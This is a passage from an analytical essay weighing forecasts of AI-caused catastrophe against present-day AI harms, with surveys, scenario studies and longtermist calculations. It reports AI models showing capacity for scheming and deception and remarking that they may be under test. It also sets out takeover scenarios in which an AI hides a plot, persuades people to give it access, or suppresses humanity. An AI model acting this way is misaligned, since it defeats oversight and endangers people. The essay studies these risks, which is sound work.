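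A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither changed the other's views much. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. So few AI experts took part that it is hard to say even what a typical one thought. In the 2025 journal version of their own survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the tournament's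 AI expert median.

Both sets of figures are now history. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out, and the survey is three years old.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which last answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, or roughly 800 million deaths. The experts gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites another estimate, from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts.

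| Date | Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| October 2023 | 655 AI researchers | AI advances cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
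| October 2023 | 661 AI researchers | Inability to control AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| March 2026 | Metaculus users | AI causes extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | About 3% (a mean) |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% |

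These rows describe different events. A permanent machine takeover that left everyone alive would count in the 2023 survey but not in the tournament. Nobody knows how much of the researchers' 5% is for extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other outcomes. LEAP's threshold is far lower than extinction, so its 10% for the rapid world doesn't mean experts have become three times as worried since 2022.

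LEAP's figures are also conditional, and the panel gives no probability for either world. The Institute once reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected its wording after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out in November 2025 that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. If the two worlds mark the ends of what is plausible, LEAP's overall figure for 2100 should lie between 2% and 10%, but the published answers are not enough to determine where.

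The threshold matters even more at the low end. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave 70%, and the general public only 35%. A headline saying that experts expect an AI disaster could therefore be accurate even if the event were no deadlier than a bad train crash. Time horizons vary just as much. A 2026 Delphi study, described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, has a horizon of only five years.

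### Are the numbers worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, want governments to disregard these probabilities altogether. They argue that a state owes people a reason when it restricts what they may do, so whoever supplies a probability must be able to justify it. They know of three ways to justify a probability and think all three fail for AI existential risk.

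One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can price a driver's risk from the accident records of many similar drivers. These similar cases are called a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor see none for extinction by AI. Another way is to work from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory connects today's AI failures to a loss of control.

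That leaves the forecaster's track record, which is a poor test of estimates of very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. The other knows just as much but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two give different answers only about one time in a hundred, and even then their scores hardly differ. Showing that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore overstate a tiny risk ten-thousandfold for an entire career without anyone being able to tell from the record.

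Some scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it is rational for an unsure forecaster to estimate on the high side.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that worried people are overrepresented among the respondents. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups concerned about extinction. Such selection can have large effects. Before a Harvard event on AI existential risk, the audience answered a question adapted from the one to which researchers had answered 5%. The audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

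The 2023 survey holds up better than that. Its invitation didn't mention risk, and 15% of the researchers who received it took part, which is normal for a survey of that size. AI Impacts reports that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so a higher response rate among worried researchers can't explain the result. But this doesn't address the complaint that the whole field attracts believers. It also gives little reason to trust the number. Field found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and when people who can't remember thinking about a question answer 5%, they may mean little more than that the outcome is unlikely but they aren't sure.

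The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of AI risk. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as the odds of death by lightning. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the issue give similar or slightly higher figures than those who haven't. Both points are fair, but even a single result that large is a reason to doubt that the estimates are precise, and perhaps that they are even roughly right.

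The lack of a justified estimate is weaker support than it seems for the claim that present-day harms are larger. That claim requires the probability of catastrophe to be small, and if nobody can justify 5%, nobody can justify one in a million either. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, because restrictions limit other people's freedom. That may be a good rule for legislators, but it doesn't make the risk low. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their essay, a reader objected that this is a confident judgment about a risk they call unknowable.

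Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. The probability of an asteroid strike has a natural baseline, which is what happens if people do nothing. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable if only to sell it. A forecast of AI catastrophe therefore combines the danger with the forecaster's guess about how well people will respond. Some LEAP forecasters gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a tenth of humanity could die. Low estimates like these are a poor argument for neglecting the danger, because they assume people will act to reduce it.

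### Could AI kill everyone?

Some sceptics set the surveys aside and ask what human extinction would physically involve. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider three ways one species has driven another extinct: competing for its resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They think none applies to AI. People supply AI with electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligent system would presumably see that it needed them. It can't hunt people, and its owners control its effect on the climate. Before AI could do without humans, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation. That would take a long time, and people could notice and intervene at each step.

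This is a good argument against sudden extinction by a calculating AI that wants to survive. It applies less well to a system that miscalculates, or to one whose human users want mass death and don't care what happens to it. The authors accept that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for instance through a flawed system in a nuclear chain of command, and they think a not-so-intelligent system is more likely to cause them. So their argument lowers the probability of extinction much more than the probability of a catastrophe at LEAP's threshold.

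In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes a project he led at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. The three-member team's hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by looking for such a scenario involving nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change.

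Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, and a few thousand would be enough for the species to recover. The team found disease more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would. That is less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year.

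The hypothesis failed because the team could not rule out two of the three routes to extinction, though it judged both immensely difficult. It did rule out extinction by accident. An AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep going after human society had collapsed.

Any estimate of the chance that all four conditions hold depends heavily on how strongly they are linked. Vermeer's team offers no numbers, so the ones here are invented for illustration. If each condition had a 1-in-10 chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. But they are hardly independent, because an AI that could deceive people well enough to hide a plot could probably also persuade them to give it access to a laboratory or a chemical plant. If the first condition has a 1-in-10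 chance and each of the others has an even chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is 1 in 80, more than a hundred times as high.

The team also set out to study only extinction. Its nuclear scenario therefore counts as a reassuring result, even though that scenario would meet every threshold for catastrophe in the literature.

### Substitutes for a track record

If there is no perfect reference class, one can still try several bad ones. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), did this for AI that surpasses humans in general, and got very different answers depending on what such an AI most resembles:

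- Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids, supernovas and biological weapons: at most 0.056% over 50 years.
- The arrival of a much more intelligent species: between 0 and 67% of existing species die out as a result, with a weighted average of about 7%.
- Earlier inventions that looked threatening: between 0.6% and 6%.

The last range depends heavily on how the analyst counts past inventions. No invention has wiped out humanity so far, so the raw frequency is zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical correction, which after n harmless inventions gives a probability of 0.5 / (n + 1) for the next one. Sorting threatening inventions into seven broad categories gives about 6%, while counting 80 separate inventions gives about 0.6%. The historical record also has survivorship bias, since nobody would be around to record an invention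 that caused extinction.

Freitas-Groff's overall range for extinction by 2070 is from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The range for the share of humanity's present resources that such an AI would come to control is much higher, from 5% to 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss this kind of exercise on the grounds that animal extinctions and past inventions are no evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The width of the range somewhat supports them, but the exercise still shows what one has to believe to reach a given figure. Someone who thinks of AI as one more hazard, like asteroids, should put the risk well below 1%, while someone who thinks of it as humans arriving on a continent full of large animals should be very worried.

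Forecasters now have some track record on short-range questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI, the superforecasters badly. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

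This weakens the 0.38% figure in particular. Someone who expects AI to advance slowly will see less danger from it by 2100, and on the evidence so far that expectation was wrong. That error also undercuts Narayanan and Kapoor's fallback position that anyone who must trust any of these estimates should trust the superforecasters', since experts in a field usually predict worse than trained forecasters.

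But the results don't support the experts' 3% estimate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were even more over-optimistic about green technology than the superforecasters. Individuals in both groups were also less accurate than a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Most importantly, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that in a later contest, the median forecast for benchmarks of AI research ability was mostly accurate. Three-quarters of those forecasters gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI. Their accuracy on the benchmarks is some reason to trust their views on how fast AI will progress, but very little reason to trust their estimates of catastrophic risk.

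Katja Grace has a different answer to people who dismiss such figures as mere opinion. On the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Grace points out that investors can't watch a particular company go bankrupt hundreds of times to measure how often it happens, so they guess, and everybody takes the resulting share price seriously. A commenter replied that traders, unlike researchers who fill in a survey, lose money when they are wrong. The comparison shows that a probability can be useful even when the event can't be repeated. It doesn't carry over well to extinction, because no market could pay out on it, so the people with the best judgment can't profit from correcting everyone else.

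*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, makes a more modest case for numerical estimates. It argues that probabilities make people accountable because others can check later who was right, while a phrase like "a serious concern" can't be checked in the same way. This works well for forecasts of AI progress, as the tournament shows, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to those forecasts.

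Insurers use another method because they sometimes have to price events that have never occurred. As part of the US terrorism insurance programme, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with the street corner and wind speed specified. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this regularly for AI. One team would write detailed stories of catastrophes, a separate team of underwriters would assign each a likelihood and a loss, and the two would then repeat the process. In the paper's simplest model, the expected loss over a period is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss per event.

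Carpenter and colleagues consider the formula less of a problem than the many AI catastrophes missing from the calculation because nobody has thought of them. They divide possible events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined. An analyst who relies on history counts only the first group and will be too complacent. Each round of story-writing moves some events from the third group to the second. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the method to restrain alarm, since an implausible story tends to look even less plausible once an underwriter has to put a figure on every step.

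It is unclear whether underwriters can do this for AI. They know roughly what it costs to close a city centre, but they have no special knowledge of how likely an AI is to deceive its operators. Vivid stories feel more probable than vague ones, even though each added detail makes a story less probable, so there is good reason to keep the writers and the underwriters separate. *Dark Speculation* sets out the procedure and the mathematics but does not yet give a probability for any AI catastrophe.

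### Is "speculative" still fair in 2026?

People who call AI catastrophe speculative may mean that nobody can give a defensible estimate of its probability, which is still true. They may also mean that the steps towards it are only imagined, but that is true of only some of them.

One such step is AI speeding up the development of better AI. In the 2023 survey, researchers assessed the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. If AI speeds up research this way before 2030, LEAP's estimate for its rapid world, 10% by 2100, is the better guide. If AI takes over coding and routine experiments but people still have to come up with the ideas, progress may stay closer to the slow world, for which the estimate is 2%.

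Both optimists and pessimists among LEAP's forecasters thought that rapid progress raises the risk because laws and society have less time to adapt. By mid-2026, Anthropic and the US government were already acting on worries about what the newest models could do. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model, which some forecasters read as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. On June 12, soon after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

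Both decisions were responses to existing systems, but neither measures the chance of a catastrophe. An export control may have as much to do with rivalry between states as with safety, and a company that withholds a model also advertises the model's power.

The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed were more doubtful that a powerful system would turn against people. They rated how likely some advanced AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043, and taking actions to attain power was the only trait whose median rating was below an even chance. But 82% thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

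Much then depends on whether people can tell what a system is doing and why. Only 20% of the researchers thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Vermeer notes in Scientific American that developers have already observed AI with a capacity for scheming and deception, and models sometimes state that they may be undergoing a test. Such a statement doesn't necessarily mean that a model is hiding anything, but if the model then behaves well, testers can't be sure it would behave equally well in ordinary use.

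Testers can't always tell what an AI system is inclined to do, which weakens two arguments for a low probability of catastrophe. Richards and colleagues relied on checkpoints at which people would see the danger coming, and Vermeer's team listed the ability to hide among the things an AI would need to cause a catastrophe.

Other steps remain as speculative as they were in 2023. Vermeer's extinction scenarios require an AI that sets out to kill people and can keep power stations and chip factories running by itself, and none of this evidence involves an AI with either the intention or the ability. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would require neither, because a person could supply the intention and the AI wouldn't have to keep working afterwards.

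## How much would be lost in an AI catastrophe?

The remaining quantity in the comparison is L, the loss if a catastrophe happens. Estimates run from about a million lives to 10⁵² lives. This range comes partly from differences between the possible disasters, but mostly from disagreement about whether to count people who have not been born yet.

### From a million deaths to extinction

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. Deaths alone understate the loss in a disaster of roughly this size. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) cites an October 2020 estimate that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, assuming 625,000 American deaths. At $10 million per life, that loss is equivalent to 1.6 million deaths, about two and a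 half times the assumed death toll. Still, survivors of such a disaster could rebuild almost everything except the lives lost, and they could find out what went wrong, as the commission did after Challenger exploded.

History suggests that people could recover even from a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. Grey and Segerie cite the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as a catastrophe from which people eventually recovered. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, expects people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilisation, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent rebuilding. One possible obstacle Bostrom gives is a discovery that lets tiny groups cause immense destruction and that nobody can erase. Widely copied software that could design plagues might fit that description.

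AI could also take control away from people permanently without killing many of them. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, describe two ways this might happen. A superintelligent system might suppress humanity to stop people interfering with its aims. Alternatively, a dictator who got such a system first could use it to police the population and replace the army, then hand power to an AI successor with the same goals. That regime could last because the AI ruler could copy itself indefinitely, whereas human dictators die, and because it would not depend on human soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders.

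Counting only deaths would put this loss at zero, which can't be right. If such a regime made every life a tenth worse (an invented figure), the loss to 8 billion people would be as large as 800 million deaths, and every later generation would suffer it again. People will disagree about the figure, because comfortable lives under machine rule may seem a small loss to some and an appalling one to others. Bostrom accepts that calling a future like this a catastrophe requires a value judgment. In one of his bleaker examples, machines without consciousness replace humans, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with nobody to enjoy the wealth.

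If humans went extinct, another intelligent species might evolve while Earth remains habitable. Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and less likely if the great apes died out too.

Nobody could reverse extinction or a permanent loss of control, so the losses would continue for as long as humanity might otherwise have flourished. People would also lose what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to choose later. Bostrom argues that people may be badly confused about what makes a future good, and that humanity can act on a better understanding only if it has a future. But an analyst who has already counted all the later losses shouldn't add a penalty for irreversibility, because that would count some of them twice.

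Irreversibility also makes these catastrophes harder to prevent, because people usually make technology safe by learning from accidents. Here they have to get the precautions right the first time, and Bostrom thinks few institutions can do that. This difficulty affects p rather than L. Bostrom also warns that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and that these measures could increase the overall risk.

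### Counting only people who are alive now

The risk of catastrophe is worth taking seriously even if we count only people alive today. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance of killing a tenth of them is 8 million.

Most people alive today, however, will have died of other causes by 2100, so a catastrophe in that year would mainly kill people who haven't been born yet. Anyone who counts only people alive today should therefore use probabilities for the next few decades, which are lower than those for the whole century.

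Shulman and Thornley base their case on the interests of living people and use the US government's methods. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such an event. Cutting its probability over the decade by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

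They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, which gives a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, more than the $400 billion they allow for the measures. About 80% of the life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to Americans who were alive in 2025. Their share is worth about $517 billion, so the measures would pass a cost-benefit test even if the benefits to everyone else were ignored.

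The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many versions of the present world and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most about $10 billion for AI. Their calculation is good evidence that living people have enough at stake to justify large spending to prevent catastrophes in general, but it doesn't show what spending on AI alone would achieve.

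### Adding future generations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. They are right if only the living count, because with today's population the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was much greater, because Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The second war would end all of that possible history. Thorstad agrees in *High Risk, Low Reward* that survivors of the first war could, and probably would, rebuild.

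Bostrom estimated that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, each for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Settling other planets would allow far more, and if minds can run on computers, the figure rises to 10⁵². Even on the lowest estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

Greaves and MacAskill use lower figures because they count expected lives, which allows for the chance that humanity dies out early. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ and their most cautious is 10¹⁴. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper shows one way to reach the cautious figure. Over a billion years, or 10 million centuries, 10 billion lives a century add up to 10¹⁷ lives. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, the expected number is 10¹⁴, about 12,500 times the number of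 people alive today.

The higher estimates depend almost entirely on the most speculative possibilities. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% chance of people filling the Milky Way would contribute at least 10³² expected lives, so many that futures confined to Earth barely affect the total. Nobody has good evidence about whether that chance is 0.01% or a million times smaller.

Shulman and Thornley object that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important would have reason to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions, medical care and parks, or pay people to live in sealed colonies in case they were needed to restart civilisation. No democracy would keep such a government in power for long. This is a good reason not to base public policy on these totals, but it doesn't show that the totals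 are wrong.

### Why a vast future may not make prevention vastly valuable

Thorstad challenges the inference that reducing extinction risk must be hugely valuable because humanity's future could be huge. *High risk, low reward* starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The paper uses this model to work out how much is gained by cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, while later risks stay the same.

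If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v and so on, which adds up to v/r. The rest takes three lines:

- Without the cut, the expected value is (1 − r) × v/r.
- With the cut, it is (1 − (1 − f)r) × v/r.
- The difference is fr × v/r, which equals fv.

On this model, halving this century's extinction risk gains the same amount of value whatever the initial risk r is, because r cancels out. If the risk was 20%, halving it removes 10 percentage points, and humanity can expect a future worth five centuries if it survives this one. If the risk was 2%, halving it removes only one percentage point, but the future is worth 50 centuries. The gain in both cases is half a century's worth of value. People who think extinction is very likely therefore have no more reason to prevent it than people who think it unlikely. Removing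 a single percentage point of risk gains less when the initial risk is higher.

Thorstad concludes that reducing the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and that lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more. But the expected loss from this century's entire extinction risk is still a full century of human life. The probability p is r and the loss L is v/r, so p × L equals v, the value of one century. At 10 billion lives a century, the expected loss is 10 billion lives, more than everyone now alive. If AI accounts for half the risk, its share is about 5 billion. Thorstad's argument lowers Bostrom's estimates by many orders of magnitude, but the expected loss is still far above the 80 million deaths in the calculation for living people.

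If the risk stays high, the gain remains limited even under more optimistic assumptions. If value grows by a fixed amount each century, the gain is fv/r, which can't exceed five centuries' worth of value when the risk r is 20% per century. If someone could cut that 20% risk by a tenth in this and every future century, the gain would be five-ninths of a century's value, because humanity would probably die out fairly soon anyway.

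### Does the danger pass?

To get an astronomical value from a high present risk, one has to assume that the risk will soon fall sharply. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and a safe future afterwards is worth S, cutting this century's risk gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S.

The first part is always less than v. The second can be huge, but only if N is small and the later risk is very low, because S is roughly v divided by the later risk. Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in a 20% risk would be worth, here in centuries of human life:

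| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Even 160 centuries is tiny compared with the billion years that Parfit and Bostrom had in mind. For humanity to last that long on average, the risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million per century.

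Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a fall in risk and finds all of them too weak. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would multiply the number of people each of their governments cares about by at most 20. That would help, but going from 20% to 0.1% requires a 200-fold reduction in risk.

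Another argument comes from a growth model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020. In the model, as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas the dangers people worry about most come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

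The last argument is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids, but asteroids are a very small part of the risk, and an AI that had taken over Earth could probably also overpower a few colonists on Mars.

Bostrom gives further reasons for optimism about a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology. It would have few dangerous inventions left to discover, and it could use superintelligent advice to foresee threats. Thorstad's paper explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI ends the danger, for example by putting one capable authority in charge of every other risk. That is a large omission in a dispute about AI, since AI may be the most plausible way for the risk to fall quickly. However, an authority strong enough to prevent every future disaster could also make a bad regime permanent.

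*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the expected value of reducing the risk stays enormous unless the chance of risk later falling to nearly zero is extremely small, so critics of Thorstad don't need to show that the danger will pass. Thorstad's formula supports this. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 1 in 10 million, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth about 160,000 centuries. Someone who gave that scenario only a 1% chance would still value the cut at about 1,600 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead as saying that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either way about whether humanity will survive for a billion years.

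These replies seem right as far as expected value goes. But they make the result depend on how likely one thinks permanent safety is, and there is even less evidence about that than about the risk from AI.

### If people who never exist lose nothing

Many people reject the premise that someone who never exists can lose anything. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill everyone alive, but the absence of later generations would add nothing to the loss. Parfit's second war would then be worse than the first by roughly the 80 million additional deaths.

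Greaves and MacAskill accept that, on person-affecting views, extinction is not bad except for the harm to people who already exist. They argue that an AI takeover is different if a large population, human or digital, exists afterwards, because those lives could go well or badly. On some narrow person-affecting views, futures that contain different people can't be compared, but Greaves and MacAskill find those views implausible. If they are right, someone with a broader person-affecting view could consider permanent misrule a greater loss than extinction, even if it killed nobody.

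One can also care about the end of humanity without adding up unborn lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes human history as a shared project that includes science, art and the attempt to build a fairer society, and says people owe that project some loyalty. Extinction would end the project, which gives people a reason to prevent extinction but doesn't give a value for L.

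Counting only people alive today can even lead to the conclusion that people should accept a high risk from AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance. To use invented figures, if a person expected to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 400 if they survived its creation, building it would raise their life expectancy at any risk of death below 90%.

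A longer average life doesn't make such a gamble acceptable, especially to people who never agreed to it. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not, all things considered, endorse a purely person-affecting view, although it may be part of a more plausible one. The extra centuries of life are also at least as speculative as the catastrophe. Without them, a living person has only an ordinary lifespan at stake, and a 1% chance of everyone's death again means 80 million expected deaths.

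## Which expected harm is larger when both are put on one scale?

The estimate for present-day harm is roughly 200 to 47,000 death-equivalents a year, while a catastrophe that killed everyone now alive would cause about 8 billion deaths. People disagree most about the probability of catastrophe, so it helps to calculate the probability at which the two expected harms would be equal before looking at estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

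### The break-even probability

As before, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L the lives it would cost. If H is present-day harm in death-equivalents a year and T is the number of years, the two expected harms are equal when

p = H × T / L.

At any higher probability, the catastrophe has the larger expected harm.

A period of 20 years suits the comparison because most people alive now will still be alive at the end of it, so the result doesn't depend on how much the unborn count. With 8 billion lives at stake, three illustrative values of H give:

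- 10,000 death-equivalents a year: 200,000 over 20 years, so the break-even probability is 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000.
- 100,000 a year: 2 million over 20 years, so it is 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.
- 1,000,000 a year: 20 million over 20 years, so it is 0.25%, or 1 in 400.

These are round numbers, not estimates. The figure of 10,000 is within the range for present-day harm. The figure of 100,000 is about twice the top of that range, which leaves some room for misinformation, humiliation and broken families. A million is more than 20 times the top, and close to the number of people who die on the world's roads each year. At the top of the range, 47,000, the break-even probability is about 0.012%.

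Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the lowest median for extinction by AI, roughly 0.4% by 2100. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, it is about 0.1% in 20 years, or 8 million expected deaths. That is 400,000 a year, which is 40 times the lowest value of H and four times the middle one. Present-day harms are larger only at the highest value, a million a year. With the 3% median from the tournament's AI experts, the expected harm from catastrophe is about three times larger than even that.

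Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure but thinks present-day harms are greater therefore has to show that those harms are equivalent to more than 400,000 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, that is $4 trillion, about nine times the losses the 42-country survey found from all scams, with or without AI. Doubting the probability is a much easier way to reach the same conclusion. At 1 in 100,000 over 20 years, the expected deaths fall to 4,000 a year, well within the range for present-day harm. The claim that present-day harms are larger therefore depends mainly on p, as it did for Whittaker, and for Hanna and Bender.

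### How far the inputs can move

The dollar value assigned to a life matters a lot because much of the top estimate for present-day harm is measured in dollars. If an analyst valued every life at $1 million, the combined harm from fraud, lost work and discrimination would rise from 23,000 to 230,000 death-equivalents a year, bringing the total to about 254,000. The break-even probability would then be 0.064%, not far below the superforecasters' 0.1%. Given how weak the evidence for that 0.1% is, the two expected harms would be close to tied.

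Present-day harms could also grow. If they start at H a year and grow by a fraction g each year, the total over T years is H × [(1 + g)ᵀ − 1] / g. The table gives the break-even probability over 20 years with growth, and for a disaster that kills 800 million people rather than everyone.

| Present-day harm in the first year | Level harm, 8 billion die | Harm grows 10% a year, 8 billion die | Harm grows 25% a year, 8 billion die | Level harm, 800 million die |
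|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0025% | 0.007% | 0.04% | 0.025% |
| 100,000 | 0.025% | 0.07% | 0.4% | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25% | 0.7% | 4% | 2.5% |

The best argument for the size claim that doesn't depend on a tiny p is probably that present-day harm could grow. Starting from 47,000 death-equivalents, it would have to grow by only about 19% a year to overtake a 0.1% chance of extinction, reaching about 1.3 million in the twentieth year. Such growth is imaginable because recorded AI incidents are increasing much faster than that, though incident counts are a poor guide to harm.

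But H and p probably move together. If AI did 27 times as much harm in 20 years as it does now, people would probably be using far more capable systems for far more things. The superforecasters who gave 0.4% expected slower progress than has since occurred. Their probability is hard to combine with a forecast of explosive growth in harm, unless that growth comes from cheap, ordinary systems spreading to more scammers and employers.

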